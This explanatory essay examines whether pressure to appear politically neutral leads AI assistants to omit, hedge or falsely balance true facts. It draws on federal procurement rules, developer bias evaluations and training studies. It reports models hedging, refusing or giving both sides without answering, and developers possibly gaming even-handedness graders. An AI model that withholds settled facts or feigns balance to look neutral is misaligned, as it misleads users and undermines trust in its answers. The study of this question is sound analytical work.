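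The adviser here is the developer, who decides how to train the assistant, what standing instructions to give it and which tests it must pass. If customers suspect developers of a particular political lean, Morris's model predicts that even a developer without that lean will avoid true statements that seem to reveal it.

Suppose a government official who buys AI systems thinks a developer is equally likely to be neutral or left-leaning. A neutral developer's assistant knows whether a higher minimum wage eliminates jobs and tells the truth, while a left-leaning developer's assistant always says that jobs are safe. If the official thinks jobs are equally likely to be safe or not, hearing that they are safe lowers his estimate of the chance that the developer is neutral from 50 to 33 percent. If he is only 30 percent sure that jobs are safe, his estimate drops to 23 percent. If he is 95 percent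 sure, it drops only to 49 percent. So the developer runs little risk of looking biased when its assistant reports facts the official accepts, but a much larger risk when it reports facts he doubts, even if specialists consider them settled.

Trying to look neutral differs from sycophancy. A sycophantic assistant would tell a left-leaning user that jobs are safe and a right-leaning user that they aren't, while an assistant whose developer fears looking left-leaning would avoid telling either user that jobs are safe. The Pander Score wouldn't detect this avoidance because it measures how much answers change with the user's belief, and an assistant that withheld the same fact from everyone could score 0.

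### Which way people think the models lean

Morris's prediction applies only if people suspect a bias in one known direction, and in the United States they do. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans then compared the answers without knowing which models had written them. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left.

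When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and people saw less slant in them. Republicans also became slightly more interested in using the models, which gives developers a reason to include such an instruction. The experiment didn't test whether the answers were accurate. Most of the questions were about trade-offs between values, and the researchers didn't think people were mistaking facts for slant.

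Results for newer models are similar. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 disputed issues. The table shows average approval, from 0 to 1, among people on the more conservative and the more liberal side of each issue.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
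| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, told to give both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The answers in the last row gave each side one short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. They did almost as well as answers that took the participant's side, which scored about 0.75. A developer can therefore satisfy both sides without telling each what it wants to hear, at least on the issues that Stray and colleagues chose.

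### What federal buyers require

The US government's purchasing rules now reflect a suspicion that AI models lean left. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order issued in July of that year, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids them from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

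All three of the order's examples concern models that went too far to the left, and it names no right-wing dogma. In one example, a model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings when it drew them. Removing the political lean would have made the model more accurate in that case, so neutrality and accuracy don't always conflict.

A developer who suppressed a true statement that sounded left-wing would also violate the truth-seeking principle. But an official looking for ideology will notice an unwelcome statement more easily than a missing one. The stakes may be high, because a vendor who breaks the rules and doesn't fix the problem has to pay for the system's removal.

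The order lets vendors show they are open about ideological judgements by disclosing their standing instructions, specifications or test results. Such disclosure could reduce the pressure to avoid certain facts, because an official who can read the instructions has less need to guess the developer's politics from the answers. Morris likewise found that an adviser who can later show her evidence has less reason to lie.

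Hall wrote in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had not yet explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid sliding into censorship. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025, and agencies have since turned it into contract terms. On 20 October 2026, the Pentagon told its purchasing officials that following the principles was mandatory and gave them contract language to adapt (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026).

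The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many other agencies, has softened the wording of its AI contract clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that after complaints from industry, the agency dropped a ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It covers chatbots, AI agents and office software with a built-in language model, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

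The GSA can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. If developers can't predict which answers will fail such a test, they have reason to avoid any answer that might.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for neutrality

Developers also test their own models for political bias. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scored each answer from 0 to 1, with 1 being the most biased. Answers counted as biased if they dismissed the user's viewpoint, amplified the user's politics, presented political opinions as the model's own, covered only one side or refused without good reason.

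The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than the earlier ones. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions produced the most. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 1 in 10,000 ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias.

None of the five measures tests accuracy. Under their definitions, disagreeing with a user about a fact doesn't count as dismissing her viewpoint, and covering one side counts as bias only when several views are legitimate, which the grading model has to decide. Correcting a user's mistake should therefore not lower an answer's score, but it doesn't raise it either.

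Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics. One pair, for example, asked a model to defend Democratic healthcare policy and then Republican policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether one answer in each pair was better or both were similarly helpful. A model's even-handedness score is the share of pairs in which the grader thought the two answers were more likely than not to be similarly helpful.

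The scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. The evaluation also measured how often models refused requests and how often they mentioned opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, refused 5 percent of requests and mentioned opposing views in 46 percent of answers.

The instructions for this test mention accuracy only as one of the qualities the grader compares between two explanations. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, which describes the scoring, mentions no check against verified facts, so two answers with equally bad errors could pass. The grader also compares the evidence in opposing arguments, so if one side has better evidence, two accurate answers may look unequal. A developer could then raise its score by weakening the better-supported answer, although nobody has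 shown that any developer has done this.

Not all graders penalize evasion. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one was little more than a statement that the issue was complex, while Claude marked such pairs as uneven.

Anthropic has also trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. On its own, this goal resembles that of Morris's economist, because it gives a model a reason to avoid true statements that one side makes more often than the other. But Anthropic also wants Claude to be factually accurate on every topic, and to give several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. The published scores don't show which goal takes priority when they conflict.

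In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on Anthropic's pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 90, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 82 and Grok 4.3 scored 53. Grok 4.3 may have scored lower than Grok 4 because the model changed or because the researchers ran the test differently.

### Does neutrality training change answers about facts?

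Training a model to be neutral doesn't have to make it evasive. The best available evidence on training comes from the same paper, in which Phan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts to treat left-wing and right-wing subjects alike. They found that rewarding balanced language alone pushes a model toward hedging, refusing, and giving both sides without answering the question, so they gave no reward to balanced answers that were useless. On their own tests, the trained model's score for balanced treatment rose from 21 to 62 percent, and its helpfulness score from 52 to 95 percent.

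Telling an already trained model to be neutral worked less well. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, its balance score rose from 39 to 51 percent, but its helpfulness score fell from 64 to 52 percent.

A model can become less helpful without becoming less accurate. The prompts asked the model to argue, for instance, that socialism or capitalism is bad, sometimes adding "Don't hold back!" An answer with caveats is less helpful by this measure, but it may be more accurate. The main results include no test of factual accuracy, so they don't show whether either method affected it.

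In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer truthful statements and found that the models tended to lean left. If the truthful statements in such training data sound left-wing more often than right-wing, removing the lean could also make the models less accurate. But the lean could equally come from how people chose and worded the examples. Fulay and colleagues didn't train models to be neutral and then measure their accuracy.

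False balance is the most likely form of damage. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested for it by asking three small open models about settled questions on climate change, vaccines and evolution while the user expressed doubt. None of them resorted to false balance after a single sceptical message, and Llama asserted the scientific consensus on climate more strongly. But Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths weakened, and after five rounds of growing pressure it stated the facts about climate less firmly. These results concern pressure from a user, so they are little evidence of what happens when a developer wants to look neutral to everybody.

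A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with a reward for neutrality and one without. Researchers would then ask both copies factual questions with well-established answers, some of which sound left-wing, some right-wing and some neither. They should count omissions and needless hedging as well as false statements. If the copy rewarded for neutrality did worse only on facts that sound left-wing, that would support Morris's prediction. If it did worse on all three kinds, the training probably made it more cautious in general. Researchers should also vary the user's apparent politics to rule out sycophancy.

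### Who decides what is a fact?

Defenders of neutrality can answer that the danger is small if developers separate facts from values. An assistant that declines to say whether abortion should be legal withholds no facts. Anthropic argues that an assistant that favours one side fails to respect users' independence. Stray and colleagues argue that neutrality preserves trust on both sides of a dispute. People who trust an assistant may also be more willing to believe it when it reports a fact they don't like, which is why Morris's economist wants to look unbiased.

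Stray and colleagues ask about policies, such as whether people favour carbon taxes, and leave factual disputes, such as whether climate change is happening, to later research. Still, participants sometimes complained that the balanced answers invented a second side. One said of school vouchers that there were "not two sides of this coin". This person was objecting to a policy, but someone who thinks a factual question is settled could make the same complaint with better reason.

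Most political questions involve both facts and values. The minimum wage was one of the 20 issues, and one participant praised Gemini's answer for pointing out that raising it could hurt people. Whether raising it reduces employment is a factual question that economists still dispute, but how many lost jobs would be too many is a question of values. An assistant that stays neutral about the policy still has to choose which findings to report and how confidently to state each one.

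The executive order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it objects to. People use these terms to make political arguments, but also to make testable claims, such as that employers treat equally qualified applicants differently because of their race. According to the order, DEI suppresses facts about race and sex, so the order's supporters and critics can both say they are defending facts from ideology.

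*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) argues that real political neutrality is impossible because giving every opinion an equal chance could violate constitutions or human rights. It recommends documenting the political content of training data instead, so that others can trace the source of a model's political leaning.

A more practical approach is to use different standards for different questions. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote rules that first sort prompts into types, including factual questions, questions about what people should do and questions with a false premise. A "should" question calls for a balanced answer, but an answer fails if it treats weak and strong evidence as equal or uses "nuance" to disguise one-sidedness. Two experts who applied the rules separately agreed fairly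 well (0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and an automated judge largely reproduced the experts' verdicts.

Such rules would penalize some of the evasions that developers' own tests can miss. But Goldfarb and colleagues haven't yet validated their judge of factual accuracy, and they acknowledge that reasonable people can disagree about where to draw the lines. A developer that wants to look neutral also has an interest in where they are drawn, because if it can classify an awkward finding as contested, its assistant can present both sides and still pass a test of neutrality.
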